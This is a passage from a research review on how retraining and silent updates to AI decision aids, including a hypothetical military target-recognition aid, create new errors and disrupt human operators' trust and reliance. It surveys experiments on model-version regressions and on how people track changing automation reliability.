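All of these methods reduce negative flips but don't eliminate them. Bansal and colleagues' penalty applies equally to every case the old model got right. A developer who knew that operators checked everything in haze could apply the penalty only to clear-view cases. This would follow the local condition more closely and leave the model freer to change on hazy cases.

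### Measured regressions between model versions

Early work on negative flips concerned image classifiers. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) then reported that they are also common in text classification, even after the slightest changes to training. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) examines retraining on a mix of old and newly collected data, as the developer of a military aid might do after a season in the field. More recent studies compare successive versions of deployed models.

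Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3. All the models received the same instructions, and the researchers compared their grades with those of human assessors. A staff aid that picks out incoming reports for an intelligence analyst would have to make similar judgements.

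*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared versions of smaller, openly released language models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The table puts some results from these two studies, and one result from Ricci and colleagues, on a common scale. The accuracy changes and compatibility scores marked "about" are estimates, because Yu and colleagues pooled two test sets when they counted regressions.

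| Update | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flips, share of all cases | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a larger ResNet-50 (Ricci and colleagues) | Photographs, original 500 categories | +3.2 | 6.1% | 92% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 (Sheng and Lu) | Multiple-choice questions | +8.2 | 9.1% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 (Sheng and Lu) | Multiple-choice questions | +2.1 | 12.2% | 71% |
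| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite (Yu and colleagues) | Relevance of passages | about +5 | 5.7% | about 89% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash (Yu and colleagues) | Relevance of passages | about +0.5 | 2.3% | about 95% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini (Yu and colleagues) | Relevance of passages | about −21 | 28.0% | about 52% |

In the photograph test, the newer model's error rate on the original categories fell from 25.55% to 22.32%. If its errors had been unrelated to the old model's, about 16.6% of photographs would have been negative flips. The actual rate was 6.14%, so the two models tended to fail on the same pictures, but the newer one still mislabeled roughly two photographs that the old one had labeled correctly for every three errors it corrected. Ricci and colleagues' training method reduced the negative flip rate to between 3.5% and 3.8%.

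The largest figure in the table, 28.0%, must be a share of all cases, not of the older model's correct judgements as Yu and colleagues describe it. The older model was right in about 58% of cases, so losing 28% of those would lower accuracy by at most 16 points, but accuracy fell by about 21. The newer model, GPT-5 Mini, therefore got wrong nearly half of the cases its predecessor had got right. It was supposedly the more capable model, and a developer who installed it because of its general reputation would have made this product much worse.

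The instructions given to a model also affect how often an update causes regressions. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with a more elaborate prompt that made each model answer a fixed set of questions about the passage, and they derived a grade from the answers. With this prompt, the same GPT update produced regressions in 11.5% of cases instead of 28.0%, but the step from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 produced them in 11.5% instead of 4.8%. Testing the model alone would therefore be a poor guide to how an update affects an aid that adds its own instructions.

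In Sheng and Lu's results, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong varied even more, from 2.6% when Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5 on school mathematics problems to 55.2% for an update of the Mistral model on harder ones. The Mistral update raised accuracy on the full set by 1.8 points, but the new version failed on 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved. The old model was weak at these problems, so some of its successes were probably luck. The same is probably true of the multiple-choice questions, where the older models got only 28% to 42% right. An aid that is right nine times in ten has fewer lucky successes to lose, so I expect its compatibility score to be higher than for most of these updates.

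Going back to the old version also introduces new errors. When Yu and colleagues reversed the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 21.8% of all cases went from right to wrong, compared with 6.7% for the update itself. In the 1,000-contact example, returning to version 1 would cause 83 negative flips, all in haze. A unit that withdraws a bad update after a month may therefore surprise operators who have learned to rely on the new version.

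None of these figures comes from a target-recognition aid. Everyday photographs and search results differ from drone video in haze, and an aid trained for one narrow job may be more stable than a general language model. But military datasets are often small and change with the theatre, and both could lead retraining to introduce more new errors. The studies give good reason to run the comparison on every update, but not to assume any particular rate of new errors.

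### What the scores leave out

Both scores need labelled cases that resemble the field. These are scarcest just after conditions change, because most of a developer's labelled pictures date from before the change. A test set from the desert is of little use for finding new errors in a forest. Old labels can also be wrong by the time of the test. After an enemy starts mounting launchers on lorries, the new version's correct answer of "launcher" will count as a negative flip if the old label is "lorry".

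New errors can also go unnoticed when a test set contains few cases of a given kind. Suppose it contains 30 lorries under netting and the new version labels them all correctly. A version that mislabels 10% of such lorries would still pass that test about 4% of the time, so the developer could not confidently rule out that error rate. Such a rate could be serious if an operator has stopped checking the aid's labels.

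Sheng and Lu looked for signs of negative flips that a developer could use without labels. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence worked well only among cases the old model had got right, and picking out those cases requires labels. Among those cases, on the larger of their two question sets, it ranked a negative flip as riskier than another case 82% to 85% of the time. Across all cases, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where chance is 50%. Sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model clearly raised accuracy in only one of three trials.

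Prastalo and Jablonka had more success with the simpler goal of finding labels likely to change. They trained one extra model and ranked cases by how much its predictions differed from the first model's. The top 30% of cases contained 58% to 100% of the label changes. A developer can use this ranking to choose which pictures an expert should label first, but not to determine which version is right about them.

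Neither score counts a change from one wrong answer to another. *MUSCLE* (2024), a paper on updating language models, describes a case where the old model answers A, the new one answers B and the truth is C. An operator may have learned that when the aid labels a vehicle "launcher" in haze, it is usually a lorry. If the new version labels the same lorries "tank", her correction no longer works. The scores also count every negative flip equally, whether the aid now mistakes a tank for a lorry or a civilian car for a tank.

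The largest gap is that the compatibility score is calculated as if the operator trusted the old version exactly where it was right, which no real operator does. If version 2 had kept all 693 correct labels in clear view and made all 43 of its negative flips in haze, where it also corrected 83 of version 1's errors, its accuracy, negative flip rate and compatibility score would have been the same. But the team would have lost nothing, because the operator checks hazy contacts by hand.

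The local condition does distinguish the two updates. Of the 693 contacts where the operator trusts the aid and version 1 was right, version 2 is also right on 650 (93.8%) when the flips are in clear view and on all 693 when they are in haze. To calculate this, a developer would need to know which labels operators accept without checking, and labelled test pictures don't include that information.

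## Experiments in which people worked through an update

Researchers have to watch people at work to find out which of an aid's answers operators accept without checking. Three teams have run studies in which the model behind an aid changed while people were using it. All the participants were civilians. Most were online workers doing short paid tasks, and ten were regular users of a website for identifying old photographs.

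### What a more accurate version did to earnings

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, reported that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the human-AI team perform worse. They again used the assembly-line game with the software adviser Marvin, this time over 150 objects. Marvin was right 80% of the time until the 75th object, when the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time.

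The other changes depended on the worker's group. In one group, the new Marvin was more accurate but still failed on the same kinds of object. In the compatible group, it failed on only some of the objects that the old one had got wrong, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares. In the incompatible group, it failed on some objects that the old one had got right. Another group kept playing with no update.

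Workers who received the incompatible update did worse than those who kept the less accurate version of Marvin. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to workers having to learn Marvin's errors again. The compatible update improved performance. The workshop paper presents these results in a graph, but its text does not give the size of the drop or the number of workers in each group.

The game's rewards (a gain of 4 cents for accepting a right answer, a loss of 16 for accepting a wrong one, nothing for computing) allow a rough calculation of how much money was at stake. The calculation assumes that Marvin fails on every object of certain kinds and on no others, and that a worker has learned the first version's errors perfectly. It also assumes the worst case, in which the incompatible version's errors all fall on objects she has learned to accept. The table shows what she could expect to earn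 on the last 75 objects.

| Marvin in the second half | Her rule | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | Override where the old version fails | $2.40 |
| Compatible new version | Old rule | $2.40 |
| Compatible new version | New rule, fully learned | $2.55 |
| Incompatible new version | Old rule | $0.15 |
| Incompatible new version | New rule, fully learned | $2.55 |
| Either new version | Accept everything | $0.75 |

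With the incompatible version, a participant who keeps following her old rule earns less than she would with no rule at all. She could gain at most 15 cents from either update in the time left, and a single wrong acceptance costs 16, so one mistake while relearning would cancel the whole gain. With these rewards, it is unsurprising that the incompatible group fell behind.

Real workers did not have perfect rules, so they had more to gain from a better Marvin than the table suggests. This may also explain why the compatible update helped, since a worker who kept a perfect old rule would have earned exactly what she earned before. Those who earned more must have either found out that large blue squares were now safe or already been wrongly accepting some blue squares, which now led to fewer errors. Workers in the second group benefit without learning anything, which is a practical advantage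 of compatible updates when nobody has time to retrain.

The result also depends on how much worse a wrong acceptance is than a needless check. If a wrong acceptance had cost 4 cents instead of 16, the worker would have needed 20 objects, not 80, to earn back the loss. A wrong acceptance could be far worse than in the game if an operator's labels feed a list of targets, and an incompatible update would then do more damage. The update might do very little damage if the labels only decide which video an analyst watches first.

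### Whether people notice a silent change

Workers lost money immediately each time they accepted a wrong recommendation from Marvin, so a change in its errors soon affected their scores. Many aids give no such immediate feedback.

*What Lies Beneath* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) studied an unannounced change of face recognition model. Its 252 participants, recruited online through Prolific, each worked through eight searches. In each search, the program took a portrait from the American Civil War and listed similar faces from a database, with the most similar first. The participant then compared faces side by side and decided whether any showed the same person. The researchers chose at random between two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021, and did not tell participants which was running or whether it had changed. After each search, participants rated the model's accuracy from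 −100 to 100 and, from the second search on, said how similar it seemed to the model in the previous search.

The two models should have been easy to tell apart. At the same confidence threshold, the old one returned 378 faces on average and the new one 20. In the researchers' own benchmark, the new model found 76% of the correct matches and the old one 54%. For some participants, the researchers also added a 12-second delay to one of the models. The comparison screen showed the number of results and the waiting time for both searches, so participants didn't have to remember them.

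Participants judged correctly whether the model had changed in 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons, about what guessing would give. They were right 56.98% of the time when it had changed and 38.38% of the time when it had not. Mohanty and colleagues take this to mean that people were better at identifying a change than at recognising that nothing had changed. But participants said the model had changed in 61.62% of the comparisons where it had not, slightly more often than when it had, which suggests that they tended to answer "changed" either way.

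| Participant's answer | Model had changed | Model had not changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Different" | 57% | 62% |
| "Same" | 43% | 38% |

People answered "different" slightly more often when the model was the same. They favoured that answer overall, which made them look better at spotting changes than they were. The three percentages imply that the model had changed in about 56% of the comparisons, so a participant who answered "different" every time would have been right more often than the group.

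The perceived accuracy of each model influenced people's answers, but neither the number of results nor the waiting time had a reliable effect. (The researchers interpret the direction of the accuracy effect inconsistently. In their results they read the coefficient as making the answer "different" more likely, but in their methods they read it as making detection of a switch less likely.) The accuracy ratings came from the participants' own decisions. Each match a participant believed she had found was associated with a rating about 24 points higher, and each face she judged to be someone else was associated with a rating about 7 points lower.

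That is a poor way to detect a new model, because the portraits also changed from search to search, and some had no correct match in the database. A model could look better or worse depending on how hard the portraits were. An operator has the same difficulty when an update arrives in the same week as haze, because she may blame the wrong one for the aid's errors.

As a group, however, the participants rated the new model as more accurate, giving it an average of 33.6 against 18.3 for the old one, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Judging from the test statistics, ratings varied from search to search with a standard deviation of about 56 points. One person comparing two searches could hardly detect a 15-point difference amid that much variation, but a researcher with about 1,000 ratings of each model could. A headquarters that collected short ratings from every operator might therefore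 detect the effect of an update that none of them had noticed.

Operators might notice a real update more or less readily than participants noticed changes in this experiment. The model could change at every search, so participants could not form expectations from months of experience with one version. An operator with that experience might notice more. But the researchers asked about a change after nearly every search, and an operator whose aid changes overnight may have no reason to suspect one.

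Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found evidence that expectations matter. They announced the update instead of hiding it. They ran three experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 361 workers judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. In the other two, 394 and 412 workers judged whether borrowers would default on loans. Every worker did 15 cases before the update and 15 after it. For each case, workers gave their own answer, saw the AI's prediction and the two features that had counted most towards it, such as a smooth cap and closely spaced gills, and then gave a final answer. Between the two halves, the program announced that the model was updating and made workers wait ten seconds so that they would believe it.

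In one experiment, all the workers received the same predictions on the same cases after the update, and only the explanations differed between groups. For one group, the new model's explanations listed the same two features that the old model's would have listed. For the second group, they usually kept one of those features, and for the third they usually kept neither. Any difference between the groups would therefore come from the explanations.

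On average, workers noticed when the explanations changed, but only modestly. In the mushroom experiment, workers whose explanations had changed almost completely rated the change 0.20 standard deviations higher than those whose explanations had stayed the same (95% interval −0.03 to 0.43). For workers whose explanations kept about half their features, the difference was 0.23.

Workers' responses to an update depended heavily on whether they had learned the old model's patterns. Wang and Yin chose the first 15 cases so that three patterns recurred, then asked workers one question about each pattern. Only 330 of the 1,167 workers (28%) answered all three correctly. In one of the loan experiments, workers who answered all three correctly rated the change in explanations 0.90 to 0.98 standard deviations higher than workers whose explanations had stayed the same. The other workers in that experiment,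 who had not learned what to expect and so had nothing to compare the new version with, showed no reliable difference.

This suggests that a seasoned operator would notice an update sooner than someone who joined the unit a month earlier. It also suggests many people would miss it, since three recurring patterns are much simpler than the error profile of a target-recognition aid. However, the workers had only 15 cases to learn the patterns and no long-term reason to try.

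### What regular users made of a new model

Mohanty and colleagues also followed people who knew that there was a new model. In April 2023 Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying people in old photographs, added the 2021 model alongside the 2017 one, with a button for switching between them. The researchers recruited ten active users, who each investigated ten photographs over two weeks and kept a diary comparing the two models. The researchers did not tell them how the models differed.

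Seven of the ten generally favoured the new model. For individual photographs, they chose the new model 54 times, the old one 27 times and both 19 times. Several liked its shorter lists, but others missed the long ones, in which a match might appear far down the page. One user found a face that the old model had ranked second and the new model did not list at all. This is close to a negative flip, and the user could see it only because both versions were still available.

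The users also developed contradictory theories about how the models worked, which Mohanty and colleagues call folk theories. One user thought the new model looked at hairstyle first, another that it looked at the eyes and nose, and a third that it focused on facial hair. Two believed the old model paid attention to headgear. One concluded that the new model could read words on the photographs. Two felt the old model was slower, although both models took the same time and the old one just returned more faces.

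Each theory implies when to rely on the model. Someone who believes it matches people by headgear will doubt a match between two men in the same cap, and someone who believes it uses inscriptions may trust a match more when the photograph has writing on it. Mohanty and colleagues did not measure whether users acted on their theories or became less accurate because of them, and did not log how people switched between models. The diaries therefore show how varied people's explanations are, but are weak evidence of harm.

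Even so, these experienced users had both versions on the screen and two weeks to compare them. An operator whose old version disappeared overnight can compare the new one only with her memory. She might decide that the new version relies on a vehicle's wheels, and if her unit respects her, others will probably adopt the idea. If the idea is wrong, their daily work won't necessarily correct it.

One of the ten users had a better method, which was to give the new model photographs already known to show the same person from different angles and in different conditions, and see whether it matched them. An operator could do something similar after an update by running the aid on recorded vehicles whose identity she knows. The test would reveal a large change but easily miss a smaller one. If the new version mislabelled 7% of clear-view vehicles, as in the 1,000-contact example, it would still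 get all ten out of ten known pictures right about half the time.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

Wang and Yin's results suggest that asking operators whether they still trust an aid after an update may not show whether they have changed what they do, though it is an easy way to look for problems.

The two loan experiments differed in whether the new explanations made more sense to people than the old ones. Wang and Yin had first asked 184 workers which facts matter for predicting whether a borrower will default. The workers thought that income, credit score and loan size mattered, and that the borrower's home state and the month of the loan did not. In one experiment, the old model's explanations used facts the workers considered irrelevant, and the less similar new versions replaced them with relevant ones. In the other, the less similar new versions replaced relevant facts with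 irrelevant ones.

The table compares workers whose explanations changed almost completely with workers whose explanations stayed the same. Each figure is the difference between the two groups in how much a measure changed after the update, in standard deviations, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| What happened to the explanations | Measure | All workers | Workers who had learned the old patterns |
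|---|---|---|---|
| Became more sensible | Stated trust | +0.27 (0.00 to 0.53) | +0.52 (0.07 to 0.97) |
| Became more sensible | Satisfaction | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | +0.69 (0.22 to 1.14) |
| Became less sensible | Stated trust | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) | −0.52 (−0.90 to −0.10) |
| Became less sensible | Satisfaction | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) | −0.61 (−0.98 to −0.20) |

Across all workers, the evidence on stated trust is weaker than the evidence on satisfaction, because the intervals for trust just reach or cross zero. Among workers who had learned the old patterns, both measures clearly changed. Neither changed reliably in the mushroom experiment, where people had little idea which features should matter.

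Wang and Yin compared how often workers' final answers matched the AI's before and after the update, a measure of reliance they call objective trust. They found that the changed explanations had no reliable effect on it in any experiment, even among workers who had learned the old patterns. Workers whose opinion of the AI had gone up or down kept agreeing with it about as often as before.

That was arguably sensible, because the AI's predictions did not depend on which explanations a worker saw. The workers could not have known this, since they never learned whether any answer was correct. Their stated trust therefore depended on how reasonable the explanations looked, not on how often the AI was right. An operator could react in the same way to an aid that outlines the part of a vehicle that influenced its label. If the outline moves from the gun barrel to the road wheels after retraining,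 she may say that she trusts the aid less, even if its labels are as accurate as before. It would be more dangerous if a retrained aid outlined the barrel, as she would, but mislabeled more vehicles.

One reason not to conclude that stated trust and behaviour are unconnected is that agreement is an insensitive measure of reliance. Suppose a worker's own first answer matches the AI's on 70% of cases, and she switches to the AI's answer on a third of the rest. She then agrees with the AI 80% of the time. If the update made her switch half as often, agreement would fall only to 75%. Wang and Yin recorded first answers, and a measure based on switching correlated fairly closely with agreement (0.63 to 0.69), but their main comparisons use agreement.

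The other reason is a further analysis of the workers who had learned the old patterns. In the loan experiments, those who felt that the explanations had moved closer to their own knowledge also increased their agreement with the AI. In the mushroom experiment, those who thought the AI had become more accurate did the same. These links are correlations between things the workers reported or did, which the researchers did not control. They suggest that feelings about an update affect reliance, but too weakly, or with too many opposing influences, to show up when whole groups are compared. Wang and Yin argue that real updates would probably change reliance even less, because their experiments made the changes in the explanations unusually obvious. That argument covers only changes in explanations, because the experiments held the AI's predictions constant.

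In the same analysis, the more people thought the explanations had changed, the more accurate they believed the new model to be. This happened even in the experiment where the explanations became less sensible, although the loss of sense itself tended to lower perceived accuracy. Wang and Yin suspect that people expect updates to improve things and take the size of a visible change as a sign of how much has improved. Participants in *Assessing Policy Updates*, who judged up to five successive updates to a game-playing agent, also tended to assume that an update had helped, though the researchers had warned those who compared versions that it might not.

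Mohanty and colleagues found a different gap between belief and behaviour. Participants who thought that the model had changed did not make more or fewer comparisons or spend more time on them. They scrolled through about two more results, an effect barely distinguishable from chance. Participants did react to the faces on the screen, which depended on the model that was actually running. With the new model, they made one fewer comparison per search, spent about 17 seconds less and had 46% higher odds of declaring a match.

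Participants identified 62.6% of the correct matches in the list with the new model, up from 56.1% with the old one. About 81% of the matches they declared were correct with either model. When the list contained no correct match, they wrongly accepted a face 25.4% of the time with the old model and 27.5% with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the better model improved team performance very little.

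That is probably too pessimistic, because their measure counts only matches the model had listed, and the new model also listed more of the existing matches. If the benchmark figures apply to these searches, participants found roughly 30% of all existing matches with the old model (56% of the 54% it listed) and 48% with the new one (63% of the 76% it listed). They would have benefited a good deal from an update they couldn't detect.

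The assembly-line workers fared so differently because they saved effort by accepting some of Marvin's answers without checking them, and a rule about when to do so can become outdated. The people matching faces compared each candidate with the portrait before declaring a match, so they needed no rule about where the model failed. A silent update is therefore likely to do most harm to operators who have learned to skip checks. An analyst who examines every candidate an aid proposes is better protected against its false candidates, but she still cannot see any candidates it has stopped proposing.

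### How long the harm lasts

Only Bansal and colleagues followed people through one change in an aid's errors and a recovery. Earnings fell after the incompatible update and settled again before the game ended, so the disruption lasted at most 75 objects. The workshop paper gives no more precise figure. The other experiments cannot provide one because Mohanty and colleagues changed the model at random throughout, and Wang and Yin did not tell workers which answers were right or wrong, so workers had no feedback to relearn from.

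Workers could get through 75 objects in minutes in the game, but an operator could take a very long time to gain the equivalent experience. The workers needed to see Marvin's errors. The new Marvin was wrong 15% of the time, so they could have seen about 11 errors in 75 objects. Suppose a target-recognition aid mislabels 7% of clear-view contacts after an update, and its operator learns the correct label for one contact in 20. She would need about 3,200 clear-view contacts to see as many errors. By then she would have accepted about 225 wrong labels, compared with about 32 if the aid's error rate had stayed at 1%.

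These numbers are based on her needing as many examples as the workers did, but she may need fewer or more. The workers may have recovered well before the 75 objects ran out, and she may recognise a pattern faster because she knows vehicles. But the pattern of errors will probably be harder to describe than "small blue squares", and the contacts whose true identity she learns may not be typical. For instance, a vehicle that someone later inspects on the ground probably already seemed important.

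### What volunteers, low stakes and quick feedback leave untested

Marvin's workers had no skill to fall back on, only a "compute" button that always gave the right answer. An operator who knows her vehicles may notice a wrong label even where she usually accepts the aid's answer, which would reduce the harm from an incompatible update. But her own checks are fallible, so overriding the aid protects her less than the button protected the workers.

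The regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth are the participants most like trained operators. Mohanty and colleagues noticed that they drew on context, such as uniforms and locations, while the online participants concentrated on the model's results. Military operators often have comparable information, such as a column's route or the type of unit known to be in the area, and it can expose an error that the picture alone would not. The diary study did not test whether context protected the regular users from errors, and they still formed contradictory theories about the models.

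Experts might also adjust faster. Wang and Yin cite earlier work in which people who knew enough about a subject changed their trust as they watched an AI's performance change, and they warn that their own findings may not hold for experts. This benefit of expertise depends on seeing how the aid performs, and a military operator, though she may have much more expertise than the online workers, may have much less information about her results.

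The stakes were small in all of these experiments. Workers in Wang and Yin's mushroom experiment could earn at most $1.20 on top of a base payment of $1.80, and Marvin's workers played for cents. The penalty in the game was four times the reward, which imitates a serious error but not the fear of killing the wrong people or of failing to report an attack. Fear could make operators check more after an announced update, which would limit the damage, but it might have no effect after a silent one, because they would not know there was anything to fear. Wang and Yin say their results may not carry over to life-or-death decisions.

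The effect of long experience also remains untested. The online workers used their aid for a few minutes or a few dozen cases before it changed. Months of daily use would give an operator firmer expectations, which should help her notice an update, and stronger habits, which should make her slower to change what she does. The people in the diary study had long experience, but they could switch back to the old model whenever they liked.

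An update may change where an aid makes errors, without announcement and with delayed feedback, on cases that the operator has stopped checking. None of the three studies tested this combination, which is the most worrying one for military use. Bansal and colleagues moved the errors but gave immediate feedback. Mohanty and colleagues hid the change, but their participants examined each candidate before declaring a match. Wang and Yin withheld feedback but kept the predictions the same. The separate results suggest that the operator would be slow to find out, but measuring the delay and the resulting loss would require an experiment that combines these conditions.

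## Experiments in which an aid's reliability changes during use

Some human-factors experiments closely resemble an unannounced update. Participants work with an aid over dozens or hundreds of cases, and at some point the researchers make it more or less reliable without changing the screen. The researchers know the aid's true reliability throughout and the exact case at which it changed, and they can give the same task to a group whose aid never changes. These experiments are therefore the best-controlled stand-in for an unannounced update, although most of the participants were students.

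The main difference is that these experiments usually change how often the aid is wrong, while an update can also change the conditions in which it is wrong. In the 1,000-contact example, the aid's accuracy fell from 99% to 93% in clear view and rose from 69% to 97% in haze. The operator therefore has to track two accuracy rates, where a laboratory participant has to track only one. If she keeps a single overall impression, she will correctly conclude that the aid has improved but miss that it has become less accurate in clear view.

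*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a laboratory experiment that changed the kind of error an aid made while holding its error rate constant. Novices searched for mines with an aid that was right on 83 of every 100 trials, half of which contained a mine. In one block it raised 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines, and in another it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5. Only some participants knew about this bias toward one kind of error. In the first block, the aid's "no mine" reports were the ones to check, since 20% were wrong compared with 13% of its "mine" reports. In the second block, the "mine" reports were the ones to check, since 21% were wrong compared with 12% of its "no mine" reports.

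### How quickly estimates follow a change

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments with 260 Australian undergraduates, 20 of whom they excluded for not engaging with the task. Participants used a set of rules to classify ships on a map into six types. They chose an answer, saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. After every ship, they saw the right answer and estimated how likely the aid was to be right about the next one. The aid's reliability changed without warning, usually after 40 ships. In one experiment, it started at 90%, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships, and then returned to 90%.

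Participants' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. The researchers explain this with a simple learning rule. If *r* is a person's estimate, each new result changes it as follows:

*new r = old r + α × (result − old r)*

The result is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, *α*, sets how far one result moves the estimate. At a rate of 0.03, the estimate moves halfway to a new true value after about 23 ships and 70% of the way after 40. At a rate of 0.01, it moves a third of the way after 40.

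The version of the rule that fitted best overall has two estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast. A person normally answers with the slow estimate and switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. Typical values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.30 for the threshold. If both estimates stand at 90% and the aid makes a mistake, the slow estimate drops to 87% and the fast one to 59%. The difference is just within the threshold, so the person answers 87%. If the aid is wrong again on the next ship, she answers 38%. After one correct recommendation she is back at 85%. Her answers can therefore swing widely after consecutive mistakes while her slow estimate hardly changes.

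The table gives the slow learning rates for the three sizes of fall and the time needed to cover half the distance at each rate. The last column gives the share of people whose answers best fit a model with no learning, counting only those whose data clearly favoured one model.

| Fall in the aid's reliability | Slow learning rate | Ships to cover half the distance | Best described by no learning |
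|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 0.01 | about 70 | 47% |
| 90% to 50% | 0.02 | about 35 | 26% |
| 90% to 30% | 0.04 | about 17 | 4% |

Only about 20 people in each group had data that clear, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the learning rates. (Their text gives 7% as the lowest share of people who showed no learning in any condition, but their table gives 4% for the largest fall.) Nearly half of the people with clear data showed no sign of learning from a 20-point fall, even though the program told them the right answer every time. The fall in the 1,000-contact example was smaller, at six points.

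Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. The aid was right every time for 30 trials, followed by three blocks, in random order, in which it was right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Trust declined steadily in the 70% block but not in the other two.

Another reanalysis suggests that people learn in occasional jumps. *The Belief Update Gate* re-examines Biswas and colleagues' experiment, in which volunteers changed their beliefs by about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. The volunteers reported a belief after each of 30 tasks with feedback, and 67.3% of the reports were identical to the one before. When they did change a report, they changed it by about 95% as much as the rule prescribes. They were more likely to change a report when a result was further from what they expected.

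This does not show that people are nearly ideal learners once something gets their attention. Counting only the reports that changed makes the figure look better, as acknowledged in the reanalysis, and people may not bother to enter a small change of mind on a 100-point scale. But if surprise decides when people revise, an operator with high trust should react more to an error than to a correct label, provided she finds out about the error.

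### Falls, rises and lasting distrust

Rittenberg and colleagues tested both falling and rising reliability. Ninety-eight people, mostly students, judged whether an image of coloured squares was more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49 and the image appeared for 1.2 seconds. The aid gave its recommendation first. For 45 people its reliability fell from 100% to 50% in steps of ten points, with 50 trials at each step, and for 53 people it rose from 50% to 100%. The researchers told participants beforehand that accuracy might vary from place to place, but not when or in which direction. Participants rated their trust every ten trials and never learned whether an answer was right.

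Trust fell after a delay when the aid got worse. It also fell when the aid got better, and it did not recover even in the last 50 trials, when every recommendation was correct. The researchers then tested 49 more people with an aid that started at 70% reliability and reached 100% by the fourth block. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that people's trust follows later improvements only if the aid is reasonably reliable at the start. However, the second group came from a later experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to the two starting points.

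In the 1,000-contact example, the labels that improved were those for haze, which started at 69% accuracy. That is close to the starting accuracy from which trust did recover. A unit whose first version was little better than chance in haze might keep ignoring the aid in those conditions after several good updates.

In the ship experiments, feedback did not prevent lasting distrust. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two of the three experiments that Strickland and colleagues later reanalysed. A period of low reliability lowered people's estimates of the aid's reliability during a later period of high reliability, and the researchers call the effect durable.

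Slow learning could produce much of this effect without any special reluctance to forgive errors. An operator who had come to believe the aid was 55% reliable, and who learned at a rate of 0.03, would still estimate its reliability at about 83% after 40 ships at 95% reliability. The same learning rule, which treats successes and failures alike, would make her overestimate an aid that had got worse. It fitted the data reasonably well.

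In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people each did 40 picture-recognition trials with an aid of fixed reliability (70%, 80% or 90%) and rated their trust after each trial. Single failures changed trust more than single successes did. This does not show that trust recovers more slowly than it falls, because a learner who expects the aid to be right 80% of the time would show the same pattern. A failure is 80 points away from her expectation, and a success is only 20 points away.

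Even an ideal observer would notice some falls in reliability sooner than the matching rises. Suppose she knows the day of the update, knows that the aid is now right either 99% or 93% of the time, and learns the truth about every contact. To favour the correct figure by 20 to 1, she would need to see about 40 contacts on average after a fall to 93%, but about 70 after a rise to 99%. Errors are rare at either accuracy, so seeing several is stronger evidence of a fall than seeing none is of a rise.

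Stronger evidence of lasting distrust comes from an experiment in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), in which people bet on whether an AI system's answers were correct. A few answers given with badly wrong confidence were enough to damage both trust and performance, and neither recovered easily. People forgave a correct answer given with low confidence more readily than a wrong one given with high confidence, although the two cost them the same.

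After retraining, an aid's confidence figures may no longer match its accuracy. If an operator uses those figures to decide which contacts to check, a few confident mistakes in the first week could lead her to ignore them for months, even if the developer corrects them quickly. But Dhuliawala and colleagues found that people could hold different mental models of the system for different types of question. An operator might therefore lose trust in the aid's labels for contacts in clear view while keeping or gaining trust in its labels for contacts in haze.

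### Whether reliance follows

People may use an aid sensibly even when they misjudge its reliability, or may keep accepting its advice after their opinion of it has fallen. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a chess experiment with 100 people and 30 trials. On each trial, participants chose a move, saw the AI's advice and then made a final choice. After trial 20, the quality of the advice dropped from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

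| Trials | Quality of the advice | Good final moves |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% |

In the first five trials after the drop, people did about as well as if they had accepted every recommendation. Their own first choices showed no comparable change, so the loss came from following the AI. Over the next five trials they recovered 12 points.

Liu also reports that only 4 of the 48 players who were good enough beforehand to measure (8.3%) got back to 90% of their earlier score. That standard is too strict as a test of relearning, because the players had earned their earlier scores with good advice. A player who ignored the AI after trial 20 would still have fallen short of it unless she played nearly as well alone as she had with that advice. The drop in the AI's reliability was also ten times as large as the clear-view fall in the 1,000-contact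 example, and a smaller drop would take much longer to affect what people do.

In the ship experiments, people were more likely to accept a recommendation when they rated the aid's reliability above their own. An operator's reliance can therefore change even if the aid does not, for instance after a recognition course that makes her more confident in her own identifications. Hutchinson and colleagues also found that after a period of low reliability, people's acceptance of advice matched their reliability estimates less closely.

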